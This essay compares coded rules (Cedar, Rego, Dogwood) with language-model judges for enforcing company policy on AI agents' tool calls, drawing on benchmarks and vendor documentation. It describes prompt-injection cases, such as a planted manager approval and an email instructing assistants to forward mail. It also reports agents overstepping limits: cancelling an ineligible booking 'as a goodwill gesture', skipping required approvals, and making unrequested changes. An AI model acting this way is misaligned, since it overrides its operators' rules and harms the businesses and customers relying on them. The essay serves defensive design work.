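# Enforcing Company Policy on AI Agents: Coded Rules or Language-Model Judgment

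## How a company policy reaches an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling software tools. An agent connected to a retailer's order system, for example, can cancel an order, change a delivery address or refund a payment. Most companies that give agents this kind of work already have policies for it, written for human staff, that cover who may have a refund, who may see which records and whom the firm will lend to. Engineers can translate such a policy into rules that ordinary software checks before each action, an approach called policy-as-code. The company can also leave the policy in prose and have a language model decide whether an action complies, or combine the two approaches. People who build these systems disagree about which works better, and much of the disagreement is about how an agent's decision becomes a change in a company's records.

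### From a customer's message to a database change

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes a simulated shopper called Mei Davis who wants, among other things, to return a water bottle. Before Davis writes anything, the agent's prompt (the text a model reads before it produces its next output) contains general instructions, the shop's policy and a list of tools and their arguments. The software adds Davis's message to that text, and a loop begins. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop formally. At each step, the model reads the whole history, produces some reasoning and picks one action. Software runs the action and adds the result to the history, then the model reads the history again. The loop stops when the agent has dealt with the request or reached a step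 limit.

For the water bottle it goes roughly like this:

1. The agent calls a tool that finds the customer's account from a name and postcode.
2. It calls another that fetches the order, and gets back a record with the items, their prices and the order's status, "delivered".
3. It tells Davis what it is about to do and where the money will go, and asks for a yes.
4. Davis agrees, and the agent produces a line that names a tool, `return_delivered_order_items`, and fills in its three arguments: the number of the order, the number of the water bottle within it, and the credit card that should receive the money.
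5. A function written in ordinary code receives that line and changes the order's status to "return requested".

The line in step 4 is a tool call, a single request to run a tool with given arguments. The model has no direct access to the database. It outputs the request as structured text, and other software determines what happens next. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses the word "commit" for the moment when the database changes, before which there is nothing to undo.

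### Where the policy can act

The easiest place to put a policy is the agent's own prompt. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, pastes in the whole document below an instruction to always follow it. Real policies can be long, and Liu and colleagues put some at around 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), the length of a short book.

An agent can read a policy and still fail to apply it. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, reviewed failed conversations by hand and found an agent trying to exchange an office chair and a pet bed from an order that no longer had the "delivered" status the policy requires. They attribute such errors to long conversations, in which the agent loses track of earlier constraints. Yao and colleagues tried removing the policy from the prompt. With GPT-4o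 as the agent, success on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, while on the airline tasks, whose rules are more arbitrary, it fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. GPT-4o is old now, but an agent can still look compliant while making little use of the policy when a company's rules match what any shop would do.

A prompt also mixes instructions with other people's text. Prompt injection means planting text in material an agent reads in order to change what the agent does. For example, a customer might type in the "reason for return" box that a manager has already approved all refunds on the account, and the agent might treat this as true.

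A second option is a model judge, a language model that checks whether a proposed action complies with the policy. Unlike the agent, it doesn't also have to serve the customer. Some companies run the judge on the transcript after the conversation ends, when it can find a bad refund but can't prevent it, and others run it before the action. PolicyGuard, one of the systems tested in *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), reads the full conversation whenever the agent proposes to change a record. It then compares the call with a checklist for that tool and passes or blocks it. Planted text can reach the judge as well as the agent, because both read text.

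A check of that kind happens at a gate, the point between agent and tool where software examines each call before it runs. Instead of a judge, a company can install a policy engine there, which takes a request and a set of coded rules, in a language such as Cedar or Rego, and returns allow or deny. The engine works from the facts that someone has arranged to send it, and so does a judge. Im traced some wrongly rejected requests to a summary of the evidence that had left out the order's status and the customer's authentication.

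Finally, the tool itself can enforce some of the policy. In τ-bench, a call returns an error if it uses a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile. But the agent also enters how many bags a passenger must pay for, and the system accepts the number without checking it. The airline policy in Barres and colleagues includes an explicit warning that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, so the agent must. Plenty of real business software probably also has a few limits built in and leaves the rest to a trained employee.

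### A refund policy in four clauses

Consider a shop with this policy:

- (a) No refund above $200 without a manager's approval.
- (b) No refund after 90 days.
- (c) The customer must confirm the refund before the agent issues it.
- (d) The agent may give a goodwill refund where the shop treated the customer unfairly.

A human clerk could learn it in a minute. A checker, whether code or model, needs rather different things for each clause.

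To enforce the $200 limit, a checker needs the refund amount, which is in the tool call, and a record showing that a particular manager approved that particular refund. The agent's own report that a manager agreed is not such a record. The policy text also doesn't say whether the limit applies to each refund or to the whole order. If it applies to the order, two $150 refunds on one order would exceed it, but a checker that looks at one call at a time would not detect this.

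Checking the 90-day limit requires today's date and a starting date. Both are attributes, meaning recorded facts about a user, an action or a resource that a coded rule can read. "The order is under 90 days old" is a predicate, meaning one separate condition that a clause imposes. This is the easiest of the four clauses, but somebody still has to decide whether the 90 days start at purchase or at delivery.

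The evidence that a customer confirmed is in the conversation, and the order record won't contain it unless an engineer adds a field and something fills it in. The checker has to establish that the customer agreed after the agent set out the details, and that those details match the tool call. For example, a customer's agreement to store credit doesn't authorize a card refund. The retail policy in τ²-bench has almost the same clause, which requires the agent to list the details of any change and obtain an explicit "yes".

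To apply the goodwill clause, a checker needs to know what the shop promised, what went wrong, and how the shop treats other customers in the same position, and it needs some view of what "unfairly" means. It also needs to know whether goodwill can override the 90-day limit, which is unclear from the policy.

Lawyers would call the 90-day limit a rule and the goodwill clause a standard. A rule fixes in advance which facts decide the outcome, while a standard names a value, such as fairness, and leaves whoever applies it to work out what that value requires in each case. Companies can turn one into the other. The airline policy in τ²-bench lets the agent offer a certificate "as a gesture" when a passenger complains about a cancelled flight, but it sets the amount at $100 per passenger and restricts the offer to silver and gold members, people with travel insurance and people flying business.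 Software could check nearly all of that against records. The drawback is that an uninsured economy passenger without status gets nothing, however badly the airline treated them.

### Two kinds of error

A missed violation is an action that breaks the policy but that the check allows, such as a $400 refund that no manager approved. A false block is an action that the policy permits but that the check refuses, such as a refund on day 60 that the customer clearly confirmed.

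Lowering one often raises the other, because the checker can't distinguish some allowed cases from forbidden ones. Suppose a judge estimates the chance that each refund breaks the policy, and the shop blocks every refund above some cutoff. Lowering the cutoff blocks more bad refunds, but also more good ones that look odd. Coded rules have the same problem. A rule that refuses every refund after 90 days never misses a late one, but it also refuses any late goodwill refunds the shop meant to allow.

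Kang and colleagues found that coded guards raised success from 86.5% to 96.9% on airline tasks where the agent had to refuse, but lowered it from 43.3% to 21.2% on tasks where the agent had to make a permitted change. In Im's study, once the strongest language-model judge had the policy document, it caught all eleven confirmed forbidden changes but also marked as failures most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

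A checker with better information, such as a reliable record of manager approvals, can make fewer errors of both kinds. Without better information, the shop has to accept more of one kind to reduce the other. That choice should depend on how much harm each error does, and wrongly refunding $30 does less harm than wrongly disclosing a medical record.

Coded rules are usually deterministic, meaning that they give the same output every time for the same input, but that output can be wrong. If an engineer counts the 90-day refund window from purchase when the policy's author meant delivery, a customer whose parcel took three weeks to arrive and who asks for a refund 80 days after delivery is refused. So is every other customer in that position until somebody notices. The consistency then helps, since one test case reproduces the fault. Model judges can also be consistent and wrong. The main judge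 in Im's study gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations when it judged them twice, but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring on 56.2%.

### τ²-bench and pass^k

That scoring comes from τ²-bench, which much of the evidence about policy enforcement relies on. Barres and colleagues give an agent a written policy and a set of tools for a shop, an airline or a phone company. The shop has 500 users, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks; the airline has 50 tasks and the phone company 114. A second language model plays the customer, following a script the agent can't see and revealing details only when the agent asks for them. In the phone tasks, the simulated customer also has tools and must, for example, switch off airplane mode when the agent tells it to.

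For the shop and airline tasks, the score depends mainly on the final state of the database. The designers write each task so that only one outcome fits both the policy and the customer's wishes, and software compares the final records with that outcome. It also checks that the agent told the customer any facts the task calls for. The phone tasks use tests on the final state, such as whether the customer's service now works.

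This is quick and leaves little room for opinion, but it can miss violations of clause (c). An agent that issues the right refund without asking first leaves the same database as one that asked, a limitation Yao and colleagues acknowledge in their own scoring. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues which found that 8 to 17% of record-changing calls in the airline tasks broke the policy even though the final state was right.

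The tasks have had faults. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 47 of 100 airline conversations, 13 of them serious enough to prevent success. Sierra, the company behind the series, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks in its March 2026 update, *τ³-Bench*, and reported that text agents that reason before answering scored about 85%. Cao (2026) reports similar scores in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, a newer test of rule-bound work on customer records, with sixteen systems scoring between 64% and 84%.

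An average like 85% hides something a shop would care about, which is whether the agent handles the same request properly every time. For this Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k independent attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

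The fraction counts the ways of picking k attempts that all succeeded, out of all the ways of picking k attempts.

Suppose an agent attempts ten refund tasks four times each. It succeeds on all four attempts at five tasks, on three of the four attempts at another four tasks, and on none at the last task. It has succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, so pass^1 is 0.8. It succeeded every time on only five of the ten tasks, so pass^4 is 0.5. The size of the drop depends on how the failures are distributed across tasks. If the agent had failed every attempt at two tasks and succeeded on every attempt at the other eight, pass^4 would stay at 0.8. If each attempt at every task had an independent 80% chance of success, the expected pass^4 would be 0.41.

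Real agents fall somewhere between. With GPT 5.4 as the agent and no added safeguard, Kang and colleagues measured a pass^1 of 0.64 and a pass^4 of 0.46 on the airline tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, pass^4 would have been about 0.17. Many of the failures must therefore recur on the same tasks, where a company could find them by testing. The other failures occur on some attempts at a task but not on others.

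Those intermittent failures are hard to catch. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, ran nine models repeatedly on office tasks and looked for harmful changes in the database. In one task, which resembles the $200 clause, the agent must wait for a board's approval before it makes a change. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, went ahead without approval in 5 of 32 runs. A company that tested it once on that task would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

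## The case for coded enforcement outside the model

If an agent sometimes skips a required approval, the company can rewrite the prompt, but it will then need many more runs to find out whether the new wording worked. It can instead install software that refuses the agent's call whenever no approval is on record, which enforces the rule however often the agent makes the mistake.

In May 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, made the case for coded enforcement outside the model in *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, by its scientists Liana Hadarean and Jean-Baptiste Tristan. They argue that engineers should treat a language model as an untrusted actor because prompt injection can manipulate it and it can also arrive at a harmful action on its own. The model affects the world only through tool calls, so the policy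 check should apply to those calls and run outside the agent, because an untrusted planner shouldn't enforce its own limits.

Hadarean and Tristan also describe the drawbacks of the alternatives. A fixed workflow removes much of the uncertainty, but the result is an ordinary program with a chat window. Relying on human approval gives up the agent's autonomy, and people who approve actions all day get tired of it. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable than prompts, but they are scattered across many services, which makes them hard to audit.

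AWS sells the product that this argument recommends, AgentCore Policy, which checks agents' tool calls. It became generally available on March 3, 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's commercial interest is a reason to examine each premise separately.

Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who works on agent policy, thinks manipulation gets too much attention. In *Music To Build Agents By*, Brooker (2026) reports that customers worry about attackers and hallucinations, but that the most common problem is persistence, where an agent keeps working at a goal after a person would have stopped. He expects limits to matter more as models take on longer jobs. This is an engineer's impression, without numbers, but it means that even a shop with no attackers would still want a refund limit.

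A model does act only through tools, but a single tool can do many things. If an agent can run scripts, each script normally inherits every permission of the account it runs under, and a gate in front of the agent checks only the one call, "run this script". AWS evidently takes this problem seriously, since it built a separate scripting system in which every operation a script attempts on the host has to pass a policy check (*Introducing Trusted Remote Execution*). *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026) adds that the network must stop the agent from sending traffic anywhere except the gate, and that the tools must not have side effects an agent could exploit. Brooker also mostly sets aside what agents say to people, although an agent can promise a customer a refund without calling a tool.

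Even if both premises hold, they only support putting a gate outside the agent, and that gate could run either coded rules or a model judge. The argument for coded rules is that people can work out in advance what the rules will do. Brooker describes a gate that limits each refund to the original price and each order to one refund. The shop then knows the most it can lose to refunds, whatever text anyone plants. With a model judge at the gate, the shop would know only how often the judge had been wrong so far. I think this is the strongest part of the case, although the limit of one refund per order is harder to enforce than it looks.

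### How Cedar reaches a decision

AgentCore's rules are written in Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Each request that Cedar evaluates has four parts: the principal (who is asking), the action (what they want to do), the resource (what they want to do it to), and the context (any other facts about the request). In AgentCore, the principal is the signed-in user, the action is a tool, the resource is the gateway (AWS's name for the gate), and the context holds the arguments of the tool call.

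Each policy starts with `permit` or `forbid`, names the principals, actions and resources it applies to, and may add conditions under `when` and `unless`. The engine tests every policy against the request and combines the results like this:

1. If any `forbid` applies, the answer is deny.
2. If no `forbid` applies and at least one `permit` does, the answer is allow.
3. If nothing applies, the answer is deny.

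The order of the policies doesn't affect Cedar's decision. Cedar has no loops, and a policy can't change data or contact another service, so evaluation always finishes, usually in time proportional to the length of the policy. Application developers report decisions in under a millisecond with hundreds of policies, according to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*.

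If a Cedar policy hits an error during evaluation, such as a missing field, the engine ignores that policy. This is harmless for a `permit`, because requests are denied by default, but dangerous for a `forbid`, because a missing date could disable the rule against late refunds. Cedar's security guide recommends checking policies before use against a schema, which describes the fields that requests contain. The checker then rejects any policy that reads an optional field without first testing whether it is there.

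### Two refund clauses and three requests

Clauses (a) and (b) of the shop's refund policy could look like this in Cedar. The name `refund-gateway` stands in for the gateway's full address.

```
// Support staff may use the refund tool
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
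  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support"
};

// (a) No refund above $200 without a manager's approval
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amountCents > 20000 }
unless { context.input.managerApproved };

// (b) No refund after 90 days
forbid (
  principal,
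  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when { context.input.daysSinceDelivery > 90 };
```

The tool counts money in cents, so an author who typed 200 as the limit would block every refund above two dollars. Counting the 90 days from delivery is a choice, since the written policy doesn't say when they start. The rule uses a whole number of days because AWS's *Schema constraints* lists conversions from tool arguments to text, whole numbers, decimals and true-or-false values, but not to dates.

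Now take three requests, all from an agent working for a signed-in member of the support staff.

The agent asks to refund $150, 30 days after delivery. The `permit` applies and neither `forbid` does, so the call goes through.

Next, suppose a customer types that a manager has already approved a $400 refund, and the agent sets `managerApproved` to true based on that message. If Cedar received that value, it would allow the refund. The shop can prevent this by first running a small function that checks the approval records. The function finds no approval and changes the value to false, so clause (a) applies and Cedar denies the call.

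In the third case, a manager really has approved a $400 refund, but delivery was 95 days ago. The approval lifts clause (a), but clause (b) still applies, and one `forbid` is enough to deny the refund. Even if the manager meant to make an exception, the agent can't issue the refund until someone adds that exception to the rule.

### Facts the agent cannot change

The second request shows why the source of a fact matters. When a user logs in, an identity service issues a signed token containing claims, such as the user's ID and role. The gateway checks the token and attaches its claims to the principal as tags. The agent can't rewrite these claims, because a changed token would fail the signature check, but the model supplies the tool's arguments. AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a refund in which the token supplies the username "refund-agent" and the tool call supplies an order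 number and an amount of $450. The rule permits that user to refund less than $500, so the call passes.

Some of the values the agent supplies are still safe to use. If the agent enters $150 as the refund amount, the customer gets $150, so misstating the amount gains nothing. But a date or an approval is a claim about facts outside the request, and a false one can let a forbidden refund through.

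| Fact | Source | What if the agent gets it wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| User's role | Signed login token | The agent can't change it |
| Refund amount | Agent's argument | The rule checks the amount that the tool will pay |
| Days since delivery | Agent's argument, unless trusted software replaces it | A late refund can pass |
| Manager's approval | Agent's argument, unless trusted software replaces it | An unapproved refund can pass |

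The May 2026 post from AWS includes its own 90-day refund rule, which compares the current time with an `orderDate` among the tool's arguments. According to the post, the gateway will deny any refund more than 90 days after the order. That holds only if something other than the agent fills in the date.

Cedar can't look up the date. Outside AgentCore, an application can pass Cedar the order's record as the resource, but AgentCore fixes the resource as the gateway. AgentCore instead offers an interceptor, a function that runs before the Cedar check and can query databases. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) demonstrates one for an insurer whose European users may see summaries of claims but not individual claims. The interceptor finds the user's region and writes it into the tool's arguments, where a Cedar rule reads it. The sample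 code overwrites any value already in that field. This matters because Cedar can read only arguments declared in the tool's description, so the agent may well see the same field and fill it in.

AWS notes that interceptors add delay, need custom logging, and require a new software release to change, whereas changes to Cedar rules take effect at once. Interceptors are also ordinary code, so a proof about the Cedar rules doesn't cover them. If an interceptor retrieves the delivery date of the wrong parcel, Cedar will still apply the rules correctly, but to the wrong date.

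### The same rule in Rego

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source policy engine that many companies already use to control cloud infrastructure. Its language is Rego. OPA receives the request as `input` and can keep other records in memory as `data`, so the refund rule can do its own lookups:

```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.user.role == "support"
    amount_ok
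    in_time
}

amount_ok if input.args.amount_cents <= 20000

amount_ok if {
    some approval in data.manager_approvals
    approval.order_id == input.args.order_id
    approval.amount_cents == input.args.amount_cents
}

in_time if {
    order := data.orders[input.args.order_id]
    delivered := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(order.delivered_at)
    time.now_ns() <= time.add_date(delivered, 0, 0, 90)
}
```

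Every line inside a pair of braces must be true, and when two rules have the same name, satisfying either is enough. The amount is therefore acceptable if it is $200 or less, or if the records contain a manager's approval for that order and that amount. The agent can't claim approval itself, because it has no approval field to fill in. The software that calls OPA still has to take the user's role from a verified token, and someone has to keep the records current, or an approval that a manager gave a minute ago won't count.

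Rego has its own version of the missing-field problem. If the policy had defined `too_late` and allowed refunds that were `not too_late`, an order missing from the records would leave `too_late` undefined, and the policy would allow the refund. Because it defines `in_time` instead, it refuses the refund when the order is missing.

Rego can express much more than Cedar. It can search lists, add up numbers and call a web service in the middle of a decision. To apply the $200 limit to a whole order, an engineer would add a few lines of Rego that total the order's earlier refunds, which Cedar can't do because it has no way to add up a list.

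Cedar's designers deliberately left such features out so that software can translate any Cedar policy into a logical formula and always get a definite answer about it. This isn't possible for Rego in general, because a decision may depend on a web service's reply. Rego users rely on tests, which cover only the cases someone thought of. *Cedar* (2024), written by the language's designers, compares it with Rego and OpenFGA, another open-source authorization language. The paper reports that Cedar was much faster and its policies at least as readable, though it describes the readability finding as subjective. I suspect that a company with twenty rules and many lookups would be happier with Rego, and that Cedar's analysis becomes worthwhile when several teams are editing hundreds of permissions.

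### What automated analysis can prove

The software's central operation is comparing two sets of policies. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that it turns both sets into formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. The solver looks for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If it finds one, the policy author gets a concrete example. A finding that there is none covers every possible request, including those nobody thought to test.

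The same technique finds rules that can't do what their author intended. In one AWS example, a refund rule never permits anything because it requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", where the author meant "or". Another rule applies to every order because its condition is at least 100 items or fewer than 100 items. The analysis also finds conflicts between rules that look fine separately. If one rule permits refunds below $100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers, the first has no effect, because a `forbid` rule always overrides a permission.

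The best example in the post is an edit to a discount rule. A shop gives a bulk discount on orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes limited-edition products. Somebody changes the exception so that it applies only when the order includes limited-edition products and has more than 200 items. The rule is now longer and looks stricter, but the exception covers fewer orders, so more orders get the discount. An order for 73 limited-edition items got no discount before the edit and gets one afterwards. A tired reviewer could easily miss this, but AWS's tool compares the old and new policies and labels the refund rules "equivalent" and the discount rules "more permissive".

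Hadarean and Tristan go too far, though, when they write that organizations need "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended" and offer this analysis as the way to get it. The solver has the rules but no record of what anyone intended, so it can't detect that a 90-day window starts on the wrong date. AWS's post on interceptors contains a mistake of this kind. Its Cedar rule stops policyholders from running a summary of claims, which is the post's stated aim, but a later paragraph describes the rule as allowing only policyholders to run it. A rule written either way would pass the analysis. Such mismatches between text and code matter more because AgentCore can also generate Cedar from plain English. To catch these errors, AWS recommends first running new rules in a log-only mode, where the gateway records its decisions without blocking anything.

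Cedar's simplicity also lets the gateway hide tools. When an agent asks which tools are available, the gateway evaluates the policies with the arguments still unknown and leaves out any tool that they would deny in every case. A warehouse worker's agent would never see the refund tool, because the worker lacks the "support" role. A support worker's agent would see it even when the order is 95 days old, because that denial depends on the arguments. I think this is more a convenience than an extra safeguard, since the gateway would refuse the hidden calls anyway, but a shorter list leaves the agent fewer wrong tools to pick.

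### Order and running totals

Cedar evaluates each request alone and keeps no record of earlier refunds, so it would miss the pair of $150 refunds on one order. For the same reason, it would miss violations of Brooker's limit of one refund per order. Many rules for agents also depend on earlier actions, because they require one step before another or cap a total.

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language that adds such rules to Cedar. The gateway keeps a history of each session, recording one event when the agent requests a tool call and another when the tool responds. A Dogwood rule can require that a certain event happened within the last hour, or add up amounts across events. The engine computes the result from the history and passes it to Cedar as additional context.

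AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a rule for a bank's agent that is much like clause (a). A refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval for the same charge within the previous 30 minutes. The rule checks for a response from the approval tool, so the agent can't satisfy it by falsely reporting an approval. But the rule doesn't use up the approval, so a second refund on the same charge within the 30 minutes would also pass. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to write a rule that accepts each approval only once.

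Hadarean and Tristan's argument relied on analysis, some of which is unavailable in Dogwood. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's analysis tools don't support rules about history, so AWS created a separate language instead of extending Cedar. Every valid Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy, so a company can keep the analysis as long as it avoids Dogwood's new conditions.

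These rules are also easier to get wrong. InfoQ describes a $5,000 cap on transfers and an agent that sends three $2,000 transfers at once. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, and all three go through. If it adds up requested transfers, it blocks the third.

A worse problem for the refund shop is that the history belongs to a session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that a new session starts a new count, and it gives 24 hours as the longest time window. A Dogwood rule could stop a second $150 refund in the same conversation, but if the customer comes back the next day, the history is empty and the refund passes. A per-order limit has to check the order's own record, either through an interceptor or inside the refund tool.

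### A rule gate on an airline booking system

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) tested a coded gate on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, where the booking software doesn't check the airline's cancellation rules. They had a language model turn the written policy into 16 rules for denying calls to the six tools that change records. The gate checked each of these calls against the rules and the current database before the call ran. If a call broke a rule, the agent received an error message with the reason. The agent had the full policy in its prompt with or without the gate, so the comparison isolates the effect of enforcement.

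The gate raised the success rate of Qwen3-235B, run with step-by-step reasoning turned off, from 39% to 54% over 100 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 4 to 26 percentage points. The gate refused 33 calls, including 14 cancellations that the policy doesn't allow. The number of changes that broke the coded rules fell from 26 to zero, but the zero was nearly guaranteed because Zhang and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that the gate enforced.

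They also tried two weaker versions. One showed the agent what the rules implied for the current booking but didn't block anything. Success was 52%, with four violations. The other refused a forbidden call once, with an explanation, but let it through if the agent repeated it. Success was 49%, with eight violations. In one conversation, the simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised the cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the booking didn't qualify, then wrote, "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture." The differences in success among the three versions are within the noise, so most of the improvement in success may have come from giving the agent the relevant rule at the right moment, while the hard block brought the violations to zero.

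The smaller but newer Qwen3.6-35B did not clearly improve with the gate, scoring 73.0% without it and 75.5% with it. It broke a coded rule in only 7 of 200 attempts. Most of its failures were calls that the policy allowed but that had the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details. Stronger agents would probably also rarely break the coded rules, though a company may still want the gate for the times they do.

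How well coded enforcement works depends a lot on the rules themselves. The rules in the experiment blocked none of the 49 changes in the benchmark's reference solutions. When Zhang and colleagues had a model translate the same document from scratch, the new rules blocked 10 of the 49. Such variation may partly explain why the coded guards that Kang and colleagues tested halved success on permitted changes.

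A gate guarantees only that the calls passing through it meet the conditions in its rules. Even with the gate in place, Qwen3-235B made at least one wrong change in 35 of its 100 airline attempts, and none of those changes broke a coded rule. On the phone-company tasks, the agent made changes outside the reference solution in 54% of conversations, often by turning on roaming when nobody had asked for it. The policy allowed all of these changes, so the gate would have blocked none of them, and Zhang and colleagues didn't run it on those tasks.

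## The case for letting a model interpret the written policy

A language-model checker that reads the conversation could catch the unrequested roaming that a rule gate lets through. It could also detect that a manager had agreed to a late refund as an exception, which the shop's Cedar rules would deny. In both cases, the right decision depends on what people said.

Companies also have their policies in prose, and the people who own a refund policy usually work in customer service, finance or law and don't write code. Once an engineer has coded the policy, its owners depend on the engineer to tell them what the software enforces. Hadarean and Tristan of AWS write that auditors without a technical background can understand a Cedar rule. That is probably true of the short discount rule they show, but noticing what a rule leaves out is harder than reading it. If a model interprets the written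 policy, the owners can change a rule by editing a sentence, and staff and the model both use the new version.

A model could also take a rule's purpose into account. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a heater 120 days after the shop delivered it. The shop's 90-day limit on refunds presumably exists to stop people returning worn-out goods, and a sensible clerk would see that it wasn't meant for recalls. A coded rule would refuse every such refund until somebody added an exception. A model that had read the policy and the recall notice could reach the same conclusion as the clerk on the first request.

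Some legal scholars doubted that machines could do this, because it requires spotting a relevant fact that nobody listed in advance. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports experiments on how language models judge rule violations, and concludes that "some genuine conceptual competence seems to be at play". But a model that can depart from the text for a good reason can also do so for a bad one, as the airline agent did when it cancelled an ineligible booking "as a goodwill gesture".

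### How Google's gate works

Google Cloud, Google's cloud-computing business, sells a gate of this kind under the name "semantic governance policies". An administrator types a constraint in English, such as "Accept refund requests only where the amount is $80 or less", and applies it to one tool or to all of an agent's tools. Google calls the component that checks the constraints a policy engine, but it is a model judge. A check goes like this:

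1. The agent sends the conversation to its language model through Google's gateway, along with a token that identifies the agent.
2. The model replies with a proposed tool call. The gateway intercepts the reply before the agent gets it, and uses the agent's identity to find the constraints that apply.
3. The judge receives the user's current request, the chat history, the list of available tools, the constraints and the proposed call.
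4. It checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and, separately, whether the call complies with the constraints. The call has to pass both checks.
5. The judge returns ALLOW or DENY with a reason. If the verdict is DENY, a denial message replaces the proposed call in the model's reply, and the agent can explain the refusal to the user.

Google illustrates the first check with an email agent. Jordan asks it to read new emails each morning and "process what you can". Sasha then sends Jordan an email that tells any assistant to forward all incoming mail to an outside address. Jordan's agent needs permission to send email, so a permission rule wouldn't stop the forwarding, but the judge can compare it with Jordan's request. Cedar can't make this comparison because a Cedar request contains no record of what Jordan wanted. The check works less well when the user's request is vague,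 though, as "process what you can" is.

In a shop, the user is the customer. The intent check would protect customers from changes they didn't ask for, such as the roaming. But if a customer lies to get a refund, only the constraints can stop the refund, because the customer did ask for it.

### Interpreting the text once or on every call

Google says that the judge evaluates each constraint "as expressed", without translating it into a policy language. AWS argues that "natural language is too ambiguous for security-critical infrastructure", but it also lets administrators write rules in English, which a model translates into Cedar. Both companies therefore rely on a model to interpret English. AWS does this once, before any request arrives, so a person can inspect the result, while Google does it on every call, with the conversation as context.

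The better choice depends on whether anyone can settle the ambiguity in advance. The policy doesn't say when the 90 days start. An engineer coding the rule has to pick the same starting point for every customer, while a model judge might pick purchase for one customer and delivery for the next. The policy's owner can prevent that by adding "from delivery", but has to notice the gap first, and coding the rule would have exposed it. A two-word edit can't settle what "unfairly" means in the goodwill clause, and coding the clause could only replace the word with a list of cases that somebody thought of.

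Google offers its judge as an addition to coded permissions, saying that a semantic policy "complements access control" and doesn't override or replace it. Google Cloud's *Govern your agents* recommends setting up the judge after access rules, which block every connection by default, and after a filter that scans for prompt injection. To show what the judge adds, Google gives the example of an agent that pulls a credit report when the user is allowed to see it but the task gives the agent no reason to open it.

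There is also a limit on how much of the written policy the judge gets. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* allows up to 5,000 characters per constraint, or roughly 800 words. A company can create several policies, but a company with a 50,000-token manual would still have to select and condense the relevant parts. Someone would then have to keep the condensed version consistent with the manual, which is some of the work the judge was supposed to save.

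### The conversation as evidence

A judge that takes account of what people said can also accept false claims. Google Cloud's advice on writing constraints gives the example of a marketing agent that may not launch a campaign without a manager's explicit approval. When the user first asks for the launch, the judge finds no approval in the session and denies the call. The user then writes that a named vice-president has approved the $50,000 budget. Google presents ALLOW as the correct verdict, although nobody has checked with the vice-president.

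That may be acceptable for an employee, who could be disciplined for lying and whose message is on record. In the refund shop, the same reading would let any customer satisfy clause (a) by typing a sentence. The shop could write a stricter constraint that counts only approvals returned by the approvals tool, but the judge would still read whatever else the customer wrote when applying it. A Cedar rule whose approval field comes from trusted software never takes the customer's message as input.

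### Eighty dollars or less

The refund constraint in Google's example compares two numbers. Cedar can express it as a `forbid` with one condition, `context.input.amountCents > 8000`, and evaluates it correctly every time. A good model will nearly always get the comparison right too, but it is slower and uses more computing power.

In Google's sample log, one check of a refund call used 1,859 tokens, nearly all of them input, and longer conversations add more. That check was about the length of the order number, which is an even stranger use of a language model than checking the $80 figure. The agent's model also can't stream its replies to the gateway, because the judge doesn't support partial replies, so customers may wait longer before they see anything.

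Google warns administrators against using "reasonable" and "expensive" in policies, the kind of words a company would most want a model to interpret, because language models do better with hard numbers. Its examples of good constraints include a list of permitted server regions, a maximum of 72 hours and a $50 cap on account credits. Code could enforce most of these.

The argument for writing a limit in plain English is that it's convenient. Someone without an engineer can write one in a minute, and the model enforcing it may work out from the tool's description that the tool's amounts are in cents. That's a decent reason to use a model during a trial but a weak one to keep paying for it afterwards, particularly since AWS's translator turns the same English sentence into a line of code.

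### Classifiers that take a policy as input

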